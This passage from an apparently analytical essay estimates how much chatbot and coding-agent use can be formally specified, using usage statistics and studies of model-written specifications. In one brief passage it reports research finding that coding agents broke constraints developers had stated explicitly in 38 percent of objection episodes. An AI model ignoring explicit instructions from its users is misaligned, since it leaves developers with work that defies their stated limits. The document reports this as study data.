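|---|---|
| Work | Documents and reports 20%, explanations 9%, email drafts 7%, analyses and summaries 6% |
| Coursework | Documents and reports 21%, explanations 20%, educational materials 11%, academic papers 6% |
| Personal | Explanations 25%, recommendations 22% (documents only 6%) |

Eighty-two percent of conversations that produce database queries are for work, while more than 80 percent of those that produce creative writing, guidance or recipes are personal. Translation is split almost evenly, with 42 percent for work and 44 percent personal. Work use alone would include a larger share of database queries, which can be run, and a smaller share of poems, which have to be judged, but the most common output would still be a document.

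In Anthropic's March 2026 report, tasks from Computer and Mathematical occupations accounted for 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February, about twice the share that produced code or other technical work in the June data. The February figure is based on the type of task, while the June figure is based on the output. If someone asks why a loop never ends and Claude explains it, the conversation matches a programmer's task, but its output is an explanation. The occupational group also includes mathematics and IT support.

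O*NET also covers only jobs, so a personal request can only match a task from some occupation. A hobbyist who builds a game at the weekend resembles a software developer and adds to the 35 percent. Even if all the code in the June data came from conversations in that 35 percent, only about half of those conversations would have produced code. The sixth of all conversations that produced code is a better starting point for estimating how much of Claude's work someone could test, although some of the documents and explanations will contain code too.

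Claude's use is still far more technical than ChatGPT's. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages were about programming, compared with 33 percent of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study. They attribute the difference partly to who uses each product and partly to Anthropic counting only conversations that might involve an occupational task. Paid work also makes up more of Claude's use, at about 46 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, compared with 27 percent of ChatGPT messages in June 2025.

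Claude.ai seems to be moving in the same direction as ChatGPT. Between November 2025 and February 2026, its ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of use. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent, and coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent. Anthropic attributes these changes to coding moving to the API, new sign-ups bringing more casual users, and students in some countries being on holiday during the February sample. People also asked simple factual questions more often, for example about sports results and the weather. The holiday effect should be temporary, but coding has been moving to the API for longer. Computer and Mathematical tasks lost 18 percent of their share on Claude.ai between August 2025 and February 2026, and gained 14 percent in the API.

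The formalizable share is harder to estimate when the mix of tasks is more varied. The ten most common tasks make up less than a fifth of Claude.ai use, so working out specifications for all ten would not show whether the thousands of rarer tasks that make up the rest can be specified.

The timing of a sample also affects its results. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends, when people ask more medical questions and seek emotional support more often. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The June figures come from continuous sampling, which smooths out the variation between weekdays and weekends, while the February sample covered only about a week.

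### How common companionship is

Companionship is a small use of ChatGPT by OpenAI's count. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of messages, and games and role play 0.4 percent. De Vynck points out in *ChatGPT’s most searched* that the role-play category includes users who treat the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend". At June 2025 volume, the share for relationships and personal reflection would still be about 50 million messages a day.

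These results contradict a widely quoted 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders, which put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles. Chatterji and colleagues think this produced an unrepresentative mix. They are probably right, because people are much more likely to post about a chatbot they have grown attached to than about a routine request such as a unit conversion.

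The 1.9 percent is only a rough measure of companionship. It includes questions such as how to apologise to a sister, where the user wants advice rather than company. It can also miss lonely users who just chat, which counts as greetings and chitchat, or who write themselves into a love story, which may count as fiction. The share was at most 0.4 percent if companionship means only role play, and 4.3 percent if it means everything under Self-Expression.

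The sample may also undercount companionship because it weights long and short conversations equally. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) cite a study by Phang, Lampe and colleagues which found that a small group of users accounts for most emotional use of ChatGPT. If those users also have unusually long conversations, the published figure understates companionship's share of messages, although it could still overstate the share of people who use chat assistants for companionship.

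The share is higher in more recent data. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* reports that Self-Expression makes up 11 percent of non-work messages in the Signals data. If work still accounts for about 27 percent of messages, non-work Self-Expression alone makes up 8 percent of the total, nearly twice the earlier average. Much of the increase could be chitchat. The increase fits the growth of Expressing messages from just under 8 percent in July 2024 to 13.8 percent in June 2025.

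Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a steeper rise in a very different sample in *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*. They paid 1,252 people to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. The share of conversations labelled Expressing, one of OpenAI's intent categories, grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country. It also grew within individual users' histories, so the arrival of new users can't fully explain the rise. The share of conversations in which users delegated a task to ChatGPT did not grow.

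The researchers recruited the donors from crowd workers on an online platform, and two thirds of them were men. They are not typical of their countries or of the world. Also, an Expressing conversation is not necessarily about companionship. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella think it is more common for someone to reveal a health worry or a religious doubt while asking for something else. That would make the task harder to specify, since a good answer to a medical question may also need to calm the person down.

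### Local uses inside broad topics

The same donated conversations show how varied a single topic can be. In every country, between 55 and 64 percent of conversations were personal, and coursework was about as common as work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used a program to group the conversations by content, without a fixed list of categories. Health formed a cluster in India and Brazil, and religion formed one in Nigeria and Pakistan. There were also clusters for translating between Urdu and English in Pakistan, for the news in Nigeria, and for users reflecting on their own lives in Brazil.

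OpenAI's taxonomy puts many of these into Practical Guidance or Seeking Information. This makes checkability harder to measure, because the broad share includes a question about yesterday's election result but may not include one about whether a prayer is valid. Scholars could look up a ruling on the prayer, but believers differ about which rulings count. Two countries with the same share of Seeking Information could therefore have quite different broad shares. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, so this is more than a marginal problem.

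### Traffic the company samples miss

Public collections of conversations give some idea of how people use free chatbots that aren't polished consumer products. *How2Everything* applied OpenAI's categories to two of these collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which contain conversations from publicly accessible sites. The topic totals below are again sums of the finer categories.

| Topic | ChatGPT | LMSYS | WildChat |
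|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 28.1% | 29.9% | 35.1% |
| Practical Guidance | 28.3% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Seeking Information | 21.3% | 14.9% | 9.9% |
| Technical Help | 7.6% | 18.1% | 15.5% |
| Multimedia | 5.9% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Self-Expression | 4.3% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| Other or unknown | 4.5% | 7.8% | 6.3% |

Technical Help and Self-Expression are more than twice as common in the public collections as on ChatGPT. Fiction accounts for 1.4 percent of use on ChatGPT, 7.1 percent in LMSYS and 6.0 percent in WildChat. Role play accounts for 0.4, 3.8 and 1.7 percent, and programming for 4.2, 13.2 and 8.8 percent. Everyday questions about health, recipes and how to do things are less common in the public collections. These collections therefore contain a larger share of both the requests that are easiest to specify and those that have no standard.

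Neither collection is a good substitute for data on ChatGPT's own mix of uses. People who seek out an unfamiliar interface are more likely to be programmers, testers, or writers whose stories other products won't continue. Small subsets can differ even more. Among Australian WildChat users, Self-Expression made up 41 percent of non-work conversations, nearly four times its share in Signals.

The collections are more useful as a hint about how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No company receives the conversations when people run these models at home, so there is no central log to sample. If these users resemble the visitors to the public sites, their role play and fiction would lower the formalizable share, and their programming would raise it.

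Including companion apps would lower the share of use that can be formally specified, because their users mostly come to talk. Nobody has published a count of their messages that could be added to ChatGPT's. De Vynck reports that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions.

Microsoft Copilot is the other large omission. Much of its use is inside office software, so its mix of uses may resemble that of ChatGPT's work messages, with more writing and slightly more technical help. Chatterji and colleagues cite a press estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Copilot in April 2025, but visitor counts would miss people who use Copilot inside Word.

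A simple formula shows how much any of these could matter. Let s be a topic's share on ChatGPT, t its share in the missing traffic, and r the number of missing messages for each message on ChatGPT. The combined share is then:

s′ = (s + r × t) / (1 + r)

In the next table, r is 0.1 in each case, meaning one missing message for every ten on ChatGPT. The assumed mixes are guesses, except in the open-weight row, which uses the LMSYS shares.

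| Traffic added | Assumed mix | Writing | Technical Help | Self-Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.1% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| Companion apps | 90% Self-Expression, 10% fiction | 26.5% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
| Copilot | 40% Writing, 10% Technical Help, no Self-Expression | 29.2% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Open-weight models | Same as LMSYS | 28.3% | 8.6% | 4.9% |

Adding Copilot at this size would barely change the mix. Even if it handled as many messages as ChatGPT, Technical Help would reach 8.8 percent. Adding companion apps would nearly triple Self-Expression's share and reduce Technical Help's by less than a percentage point. If companion apps handled half as many messages as ChatGPT, Self-Expression would make up about a third of the total and Technical Help about 5 percent.

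## What people delegate to agents

People use agents mainly for software work, which includes much besides writing code. The most detailed evidence comes from Codex, OpenAI's agent, which began in April 2025 as a command-line tool for programmers and now also drafts documents, analyses data and operates other applications. Agents have far fewer users than chat assistants but produce a large part of the output, so they matter much more to an estimate weighted by tokens than to one weighted by users.

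### Who uses Codex, and how much

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of Codex users. Individual users have personal plans, from Free to Pro. Organizational users have Business or Enterprise accounts, which the 2025 ChatGPT study left out. The third group is OpenAI staff, who have no usage limits and get training and advice from colleagues. Johnston and colleagues treat the staff as a preview of adoption when nothing hinders it, and warn that a typical company looks different. As in the ChatGPT study, language models labelled the requests and no researcher read them.

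The figures below are for June 2026. A skill is a reusable set of instructions that a user, a team or OpenAI has written for one kind of task.

| | Individual users | Organizational users | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who used at least one skill in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
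| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Fewer than 1 percent of active individual users use Codex, but they account for 16.5 percent of tokens. On average, they each get at least about 20 times as much output from Codex as the average active user gets from ChatGPT. The same calculation for organizational users gives a ratio of about ten.

The gap also appears within single occupations. The average engineer with an organizational account gets 26.8 percent of their tokens from Codex, but Codex produces 88.3 percent of all engineers' tokens combined. In legal roles, a few people have delegated a lot of work to Codex and most have never opened it, so the two figures are 1.9 and 17.6 percent.

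Codex use is only an approximate measure of agent use. In the week before 11 June 2026, Codex called an external tool in 60.3 percent of turns (a turn is one user message and everything the system does in response), and ChatGPT did so in 21.9 percent. The remaining Codex turns probably include many plain questions and answers. Tool use is also common in chat. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's users also used Codex, and each sent ten times as many turns there as the average user sends to ChatGPT, ChatGPT would still account for more than three quarters of the turns that use a tool across the two products. Many of these will be simple web searches, and Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect measure of how agentic a system is.

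The Next Web points out that all these numbers come from OpenAI, which sells Codex. The company has an interest in reporting fast growth and wide adoption. It has less reason to skew the mix of tasks towards one kind of software work, and the formalizable share depends more on that mix than on growth or adoption.

### Software work is more than writing code

Johnston and colleagues classify each request by the outcome the user wants, regardless of which tools the agent uses. If someone asks Codex to fix a crash, and the agent reads the logs, searches the web and saves the change to the project's history, the request should count as bug fixing. Classifying by outcome is better than classifying by topic for estimating how much use can be formally specified, because a specification also describes an outcome. The classification has ten broad categories, divided into more than 40 narrower ones.

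| Category | What users ask for |
|---|---|
| Engineering operations | Managing repositories (the stores that hold a project's code and its history), release pipelines, environments and scheduled jobs; investigating faults in live systems |
| Code implementation | New features, interfaces, prototypes and games; restructuring code; fixing bugs |
| Code understanding | Answers about existing code; plans made before coding starts |
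| Application management | Configuring Codex itself; entering data into forms; carrying out actions on websites |
| Code validation | Writing and running tests; security audits |
| Data analysis | Retrieving, interpreting, cleaning and labelling data |
| Research | Searching internal documents, the web and market information |
| Knowledge artifacts | Documents, slides, spreadsheets, PDFs and images |
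| Collaboration | Messages, scheduling, task lists and meeting notes |
| Business function workflows | Processes in finance, sales, marketing, product design, support, recruiting and law |

The first five categories account for a large share of requests in all three groups. Organizational users concentrate more on coding, while OpenAI's staff delegate more research, business processes and engineering operations. Johnston and colleagues count application management as software work, although it includes ordinary office tasks such as filling in a customer record or booking something on a website.

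OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that, in a sample of more than 10 million messages at companies, coding and "system or agent operations" together made up nearly 75 percent of messages to agents, while writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT. Operations made up a large share even in departments with few programmers, at 32 percent of messages in recruiting and 26 percent in sales. In design, coding made up almost 60 percent of agentic messages.

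Data from outside OpenAI show how little of this is new code. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues of real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, gives these shares of prompts:

| What the developer wanted | Share of prompts | Share without "other" |
|---|---|---|
| To understand existing code or behaviour | 18.2% | 26.6% |
| To manage versions of the code with Git | 12.6% | 18.4% |
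| To create new code | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| To debug | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| To restructure code, write tests, set up connections and so on | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Other | 31.5% | |

Only about one prompt in eight asked for new code. More than a quarter of the classifiable prompts asked for an explanation, which produces nothing to run. But after a Git operation, a program can inspect the repository to check whether two branches have merged. An estimate that treated all agent programming as code to be tested would therefore wrongly count explanations as testable and miss Git operations that a program can check.

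The "other" row also matters for the Codex mix, because Johnston and colleagues drop requests that their classifier labels as "other" before they calculate the shares. If such requests are nearly as common in Codex as in *SWE-chat*, and if they are also harder to write a condition for, the published mix makes real use look more checkable than it is.

Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while people used it more to deploy and run code, analyze data and write non-code documents. Debugging is the part of programming most likely to start from a visible failure, so its decline probably lowers the share of sessions that come with a ready-made check. The increase in deployment may offset some of this, since a program can test whether a service responds. The same study counts a coding session as successful only if there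 is evidence such as passing tests or committed work. A commit is much weaker evidence than a passing test, because people can commit code that doesn't work.

### Agents outside software

Developers are still the majority of Codex users. Johnston and colleagues assign each user the persona that best fits most of their recent requests. Adding up the rounded figures for the separate personas gives these totals:

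| Persona | Organizational users | Individual users |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 68% | About 59% |
| General knowledge workers | About 26% | About 30% |
| Personal users | About 4% | About 8% |

OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), from the same month, puts knowledge workers at only about 20 percent of Codex users and personal users at just over 5 percent, so these totals are approximate. The labels are also based on what people ask for, so they may not match their jobs. A marketing manager who spends a month building a dashboard would be labeled a developer. In a small test on employees, though, the classifier put more than 90 percent of engineers and more than 90 percent of sales staff in the expected group.

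Few people use coding agents for relationships and communication, a kind of use that lowers the formalizable share in chat. The persona for this use covers 0.2 percent of organizational and 0.4 percent of individual Codex users.

Knowledge workers use Codex for a mixture of office and technical work. In a given week, 72 percent of them use it to produce documents or other artifacts, 47 percent for engineering operations, 46 percent to write code and 41 percent for research. These percentages overlap because they count everyone who did each activity at least once, so they can't be used to weight the activities by amount of work. Drafting one report counts as much as a week of coding. The companion post to the Codex study, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), gives a figure closer to such a weight. Among OpenAI's own staff in business functions, over a quarter of the work done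 with Codex was engineering or coding.

Use outside engineering is growing fastest, from a low base. Between February and the publication of *Enterprise signals*, the number of weekly Codex users at companies grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. OpenAI says engineers came first because codebases supply clear context and tests make results easier to verify, whereas much other knowledge work is "difficult to specify" and has no clear criteria for checking the result. If this is right, today's agent tasks are checkable partly because people began with tasks they could check. As agents spread to lawyers and recruiters, the fraction of agents' work that can be specified should fall, unless people find new ways to write conditions.

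Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has data on less technical use. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, a 2025 study by Yang, Yonack and colleagues found that early users of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gave it tasks in productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, reports that people use Comet mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. It also notes that the published evidence comes mainly from American platforms, with little on Chinese ones.

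A program can check the results of some shopping requests but not others, even when the agent clicks through much the same pages. For "Order the same printer ink as last time", a program can compare the new order with the previous one, but "Find me a good winter coat" has no such condition to check.

In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) used Perplexity's logs to compare its conversational Search with Computer, a more autonomous product. They matched sessions that opened with nearly identical queries to hold the task constant, and found that Computer did 26 minutes of autonomous work per session, against 33 seconds for Search. They also found that, overall, queries to Computer more often cross the boundaries between occupations and more often combine several interdependent subtasks.

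### Are longer requests harder to specify?

People are giving Codex larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read a sample of requests and estimate how much hands-on time each would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4 percent in December 2025 to 70.2 percent by May 2026. For eight-hour requests, the share rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent.

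These figures describe each user's biggest request of the month, and they can rise even if the typical request stays the same. If a fraction p of requests are eight-hour jobs, a user who sends n requests has this chance of sending at least one:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each request has a fixed 1 in 200 chance of being an eight-hour job. A user who sends four requests a month has a 2 percent chance of sending at least one such job, and a user who sends 59 has a chance of about 26 percent. Requests per user would have to grow about fifteenfold to explain the whole rise, which seems too much, but growth in requests could explain part of it.

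The estimates are rough. The sample is 0.1 percent of individual users, drawn only from those who let OpenAI train on their data, and OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". To test the classifier, Johnston and colleagues ran it on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty score, so it can evidently tell easy problems from hard ones. But contest problems are self-contained, exactly stated and much shorter than a working day, so the test is little evidence of how well the classifier estimates a vague request that would take eight hours.

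Long tasks can still be formally specified. Porting a large program to another language could take a team months, but "behaves the same as the old one" may cover most of the specification. Choosing a name for a shop takes only an afternoon and has no checkable condition. Bundling tasks together, however, can reduce the share of requests that can be specified. A user might need to clean a sales spreadsheet, calculate quarterly totals, and write a summary that will persuade the board. In chat, these might be three requests, two of them checkable. Given to an agent as one job, they become a single request whose whole outcome no program can check, so the formalizable share for this user drops from two thirds to zero although the work is identical.

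The share of jobs that are checkable throughout falls as jobs bundle more parts, at a rate that depends on how the parts are related. If each part has a 90 percent chance of having a checkable condition, and the parts are independent, a job with five parts has a 59 percent chance of being checkable throughout and a job with ten parts has a 35 percent chance. If either all the parts have a checkable condition or none do, the chance stays at 90 percent for any number of parts. Software jobs are probably closer to the second case, since one test suite can cover many changes, while office jobs that combine figures with prose are closer to the first.

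Even a job made entirely of checkable parts can fail as a whole. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) observes that handing one part of a task to an AI makes that part more efficient but makes it fit the rest less well, and recommends reviewing the result against the overall goal. For instance, two spreadsheets can each be correct but count customers differently. Someone then has to specify how the parts should fit together or judge the fit themselves. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 long tasks, proposes that agents take the steps that are easy to program and people take those where agents fall short. A verifier could follow the same division, but it would then guarantee individual steps and not the finished job.

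Agents also give people a reason to bundle. The task model described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Yang, assumes that an agent has a higher fixed cost of delegation than a conversational tool but a lower cost for each step. In a simple version, a task with n steps costs the user c × n minutes in chat and F + a × n minutes with an agent. The agent is cheaper when

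n > F / (c − a)

When delegating a task takes a fixed 12 minutes plus 1 minute per step, and chat takes 3 minutes per step, delegating saves time on tasks of more than six steps. Part of the fixed time is presumably spent explaining what is wanted. Users therefore have to state more in advance for an agent than for a chatbot, so their requests tend to be longer but better described.

The share of active Codex users who used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4 percent on 1 March 2026 to 26.6 percent on 11 June. Skills save users from explaining the same background each time. Some could contain an acceptance test, but Johnston and colleagues' examples include team writing standards and chart guidelines, which a reader would still have to interpret.

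Users also seem to begin with a broad job and then ask for narrower changes. The first turn of a Codex thread is more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour. A user might ask for "Build me a booking page", then "show the dates in British format". The second request is much easier to check, but counting turns weights both equally. Counting whole threads instead would give a lower formalizable share and come closer to what the user set out to get.

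Longer requests are probably harder to specify as a whole, because more of them include a part that needs judgement. The size of the effect is unknown, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has labelled requests for both length and checkability.

### Autonomy as a substitute for specifiability

Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). This rating is a flawed measure of specifiability because it places translation next to calculation and because it depends on the product. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 26 of 31 types of output scored higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. Scripts and code snippets, for example, scored 0.53 points higher. The average difference across all conversations was 0.37 points. About two thirds of it came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs.

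A better model also doesn't fully explain the gap. Claude Code sessions run on Opus, Anthropic's more capable line, far more often than chats do, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations on the smaller Sonnet models. The rating partly measures how people choose to work, because the same task would score the same in both products if the rating measured only how easy the task is to specify.

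Other researchers define "autonomy" in still other ways. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), it means the most complex class of task that an agent can reliably finish from start to end, so it rises when the agent improves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) treats it as a property of the product, so Comet has the same rating whether it is buying printer ink or choosing a coat. Comet is at the highest level in the index because it carries on without asking for approval once a user has started it.

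Blog posts illustrate the difficulty with Anthropic's scale. People ask for similar posts in both products, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces one takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contains a single human prompt. Over 13 rounds, the user can judge each draft by their own taste, rejecting a dull opening or asking for a shorter ending before accepting the result. The single prompt may state all of those preferences, or the user may accept whatever Claude Code produces, perhaps from a prompt they reuse every week. Only a prompt that states the preferences would bring the post closer to having a specification, and a reader would still have to decide whether the post was worth reading.

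Heavy users of agents have less and less time to read what their agents produce. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours a day. Employees at the 99th percentile ran several agents at once, for a total of about 71 hours of agent work a day, and nobody can read all of that output closely.

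## Specifying programming and mathematics requests

Programming and mathematics include the requests that are easiest to specify, along with many that no program could check. Even the easy ones take some care. Suppose a user asks an assistant to "sort these records by surname and keep ties in order", meaning that people with the same surname should stay in the order they were in before. If the input records are x(1) to x(n) and the output records are y(1) to y(m), a full specification has three parts:

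- Order: if i < j, then surname(y(i)) ≤ surname(y(j)).
- Permutation: m = n, and there is a one-to-one matching π between output and input positions such that y(i) = x(π(i)).
- Stability: if i < j and surname(y(i)) = surname(y(j)), then π(i) < π(j).

Requiring only that the output be in order isn't enough, because an empty list would pass. The table shows how the conditions rule out wrong answers for the input Ann Ng, Tom Baker, Bo Ng.

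| Output | Order | Permutation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty list | Met | Not met | No matching to compare |
| Tom Baker, Ann Ng, Ann Ng | Met | Not met | No matching to compare |
| Tom Baker, Bo Ng, Ann Ng | Met | Met | Not met |
| Tom Baker, Ann Ng, Bo Ng | Met | Met | Met |

For any input, exactly one output meets all three conditions. The user still has to decide what alphabetical order means for surnames, because Dutch directories list "de Vries" under V and Belgian ones list it under D.

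"Make the dashboard faster and cleaner" has no checkable specification as a whole, although "faster" can be measured. A program could compare loading times before and after the change, but then a gain of one millisecond would count as "faster". If someone picks a threshold, such as loading within two seconds in 95 of 100 attempts on an office laptop, a program can test for it. No similar test works for "cleaner", which could refer to the layout or the code. The team could limit the number of charts on a page, but a page within the limit can still look cluttered.

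### What real coding requests supply

Few developers state a success condition when they first ask a coding agent for something. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) analysed 718 opening prompts from *SWE-chat*, the collection of real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. The study kept only requests to create or debug code and used a language model to label the information in each one. In 64.2 percent of the prompts, the developer stated only the problem.

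The table compares the bug-fix requests with those in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used sets of programming tasks from public code repositories. Each task comes with tests.

| Information in the request | Real prompts (427) | Benchmark problems (845) |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | 99.8% | 100% |
| The desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 8.9% | 66.9% |
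| The software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Other details, such as links and dates | 26.9% | 47.8% |

A request that doesn't state the desired behaviour may still imply it. "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" implies that the server must not crash, but leaves open whether it should return an error message or an empty result. Kim and colleagues gave four models the same benchmark bugs with and without a statement of the desired behaviour. The models fixed about 54 percent of the bugs with the statement and about 46 percent without it, when they had to infer the desired behaviour from the problem and the code. Steps to reproduce the problem, which a developer could turn directly into a test, made no measurable difference.

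The 85 percent figure applies only to bugs that already had a test, so it doesn't cover complaints about an ugly layout. But it suggests that someone who knows the code could write a specification for many short bug reports without asking the user much.

The 5.4 percent figure probably understates how often a written condition exists. Kim and colleagues began with 1,589 opening requests and dropped more than half because the user had not written them. The dropped requests included 523 plans drafted by Claude Code, which may well have listed requirements. The study also left out requests developers made later in a session. The comparison doesn't apply to feature requests, because describing a feature already describes the desired behaviour.

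Explicit requests for tests are uncommon in *SWE-chat*. However, a prompt like "fix this and add a test" would probably count as debugging, so the share of prompts that mention a test is unknown.

Developers correct agents much more often than they state the desired behaviour in advance. In the September 2026 version of *SWE-chat*, they pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts in Claude Code sessions, or 50.2 percent counting interruptions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns.

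Pushback includes corrections ("the API uses POST, not GET"), refusals ("undo that") and reports that something doesn't work. A developer who reports that the page still crashes had a condition that a program could have tested. But a developer may refuse working code only as a matter of taste, and some corrections are changes of mind. Front-end work, which covers what users see and click on, has one of the two highest pushback rates, at 74 percent. This fits the dashboard example, where appearance is harder to specify than speed.

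The pushback figures are rough. On 100 prompts that people also labelled, the labelling model was right about whether a prompt was pushback 79 percent of the time. The developers all chose to publish their session logs, and about 16 percent of sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions are often missing if the developer gave up and discarded the agent's work.

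Pushback doesn't always mean that the request was vague. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions, over a quarter of them from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer's objection revealed a mismatch with the agent. The agent had misread the developer's intention in 26.95 percent of episodes, and in 44.10 percent of those misreadings the instruction had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and got a page that scrolled endlessly. Misreadings of incomplete instructions like this make up about 12 percent of all episodes.

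In 38.33 percent of episodes, the agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated explicitly. This was more common than misreading the developer's intentions, and an automatic check might have caught some of the violations. But many of the broken constraints, such as an instruction to stop asking for confirmation, concerned the agent's conduct rather than the finished code.

### When models write the specification

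If developers don't write formal specifications, language models might do it for them. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 303 functions in the programming language C. VeriFast is a tool that proves that C code meets the conditions written next to it, including conditions on memory use. Three models each received every function in three forms and had to add whatever VeriFast needed for the proof. VeriFast verified 855 of the 2,727 results, or 31.4 percent.

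| What the model received with the code | Share that verified |
|---|---|
| A description in English | 24.6% |
| Formal conditions for what the function does | 29.5% |
| The same conditions, plus further formal details the proof needs | 39.9% |

These figures mostly measure how well the models could use VeriFast. Verifying a short function that adds a value to the end of a list takes 34 lines of annotation for 16 lines of code. Most of the annotation guides the proof, for example by stating what stays true each time a loop repeats. When the models started from English, Fan and colleagues judged the models' conditions to be equivalent to the intended ones, or stricter, in 83 percent of cases, but only 24.6 percent of the functions verified. They repaired a sample of the failures by hand and traced 94 percent of the errors in it to gaps in the models' knowledge of VeriFast.

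The 83 percent figure depends on judgement. Two researchers compared each formal condition with the original and disagreed on more than 275 of the 909 English cases, because the English was ambiguous. People who turn requests into specifications will face the same ambiguity, which a prover cannot resolve.

The formal conditions in the list example are also weak. They require only that the list have no loops before and after the function runs, so a function that ignored the new value and returned the old list would meet them.

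All 303 functions already had a version that VeriFast accepts, so every one of them can be specified. Yet the models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which are well behind current ones, produced a verified version less than a third of the time. A failed proof attempt is therefore not evidence that a task can't be specified. Most of the functions came from VeriFast's own examples and tutorials, so they don't show that every programming task can be specified.

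It is hard even to tell whether a model's specification is right. For *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts first spent several person-weeks specifying all 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. One exercise is to sort every third item of a list and leave the rest in place. Its specification needs a permutation condition for the same reason the surname example does.

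Six models then wrote their own specifications for Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks formal proofs. They received a correct program along with each description, an advantage they wouldn't have with most real requests. Yang and colleagues tested each specification on concrete examples. A good one should accept every correct pair of input and output, and reject pairs produced by a program with a deliberately inserted fault. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got these results:

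| Stage | Specifications left |
|---|---|
| Written by the model | 164 |
| Rocq accepts the syntax | 128 |
| The model proves that the specification accepts the first correct example | 100 |
| It proves this for all correct examples, about 756 per problem | 46 |
| It finds no proof that the specification accepts a wrong example, out of 10 per problem | 46 |

The final score is 28.05 percent, but the experts' own specifications scored only slightly higher. The same model could prove that they accept all the correct examples for only 50 of the 164 problems, or 30.49 percent. If the experts' specifications are correct, the test wrongly rejected about 70 percent of them. As Yang and colleagues point out, only a successful proof is reliable evidence. A model's specification can fail the test because it is wrong or because the prover couldn't find a proof that exists.

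The last stage can make the opposite mistake and pass a specification that is too permissive. The model first judges whether the specification would accept a wrong example, and tries to prove it only if it thinks so, so a misjudgment lets the specification through. This stage removed none of the six models' specifications. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the surviving specifications are precise, but the check may be weak.

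In an older experiment, *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) tested how well models write specifications for 700 Java programs. A verifier confirmed about 10 percent of the specifications from the better models, and 16.6 percent at best with more elaborate prompts. The paper counts "unknown" separately from failure, because a verifier that reaches no conclusion hasn't found a violation.

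They also call a specification consistent if everything in it is true of the program, and complete if it covers everything the program does. Both properties describe how well the specification matches the program, not how well it matches what the user wanted. If a sorting program loses repeated records, a consistent and complete specification of it will include that behavior.

### Tests as specifications

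Developers usually specify software with tests, and tests can be wrong even after experts have reviewed them. SWE-bench Verified was meant to contain only well-specified tasks. Kim and colleagues report that 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests, leaving 500.

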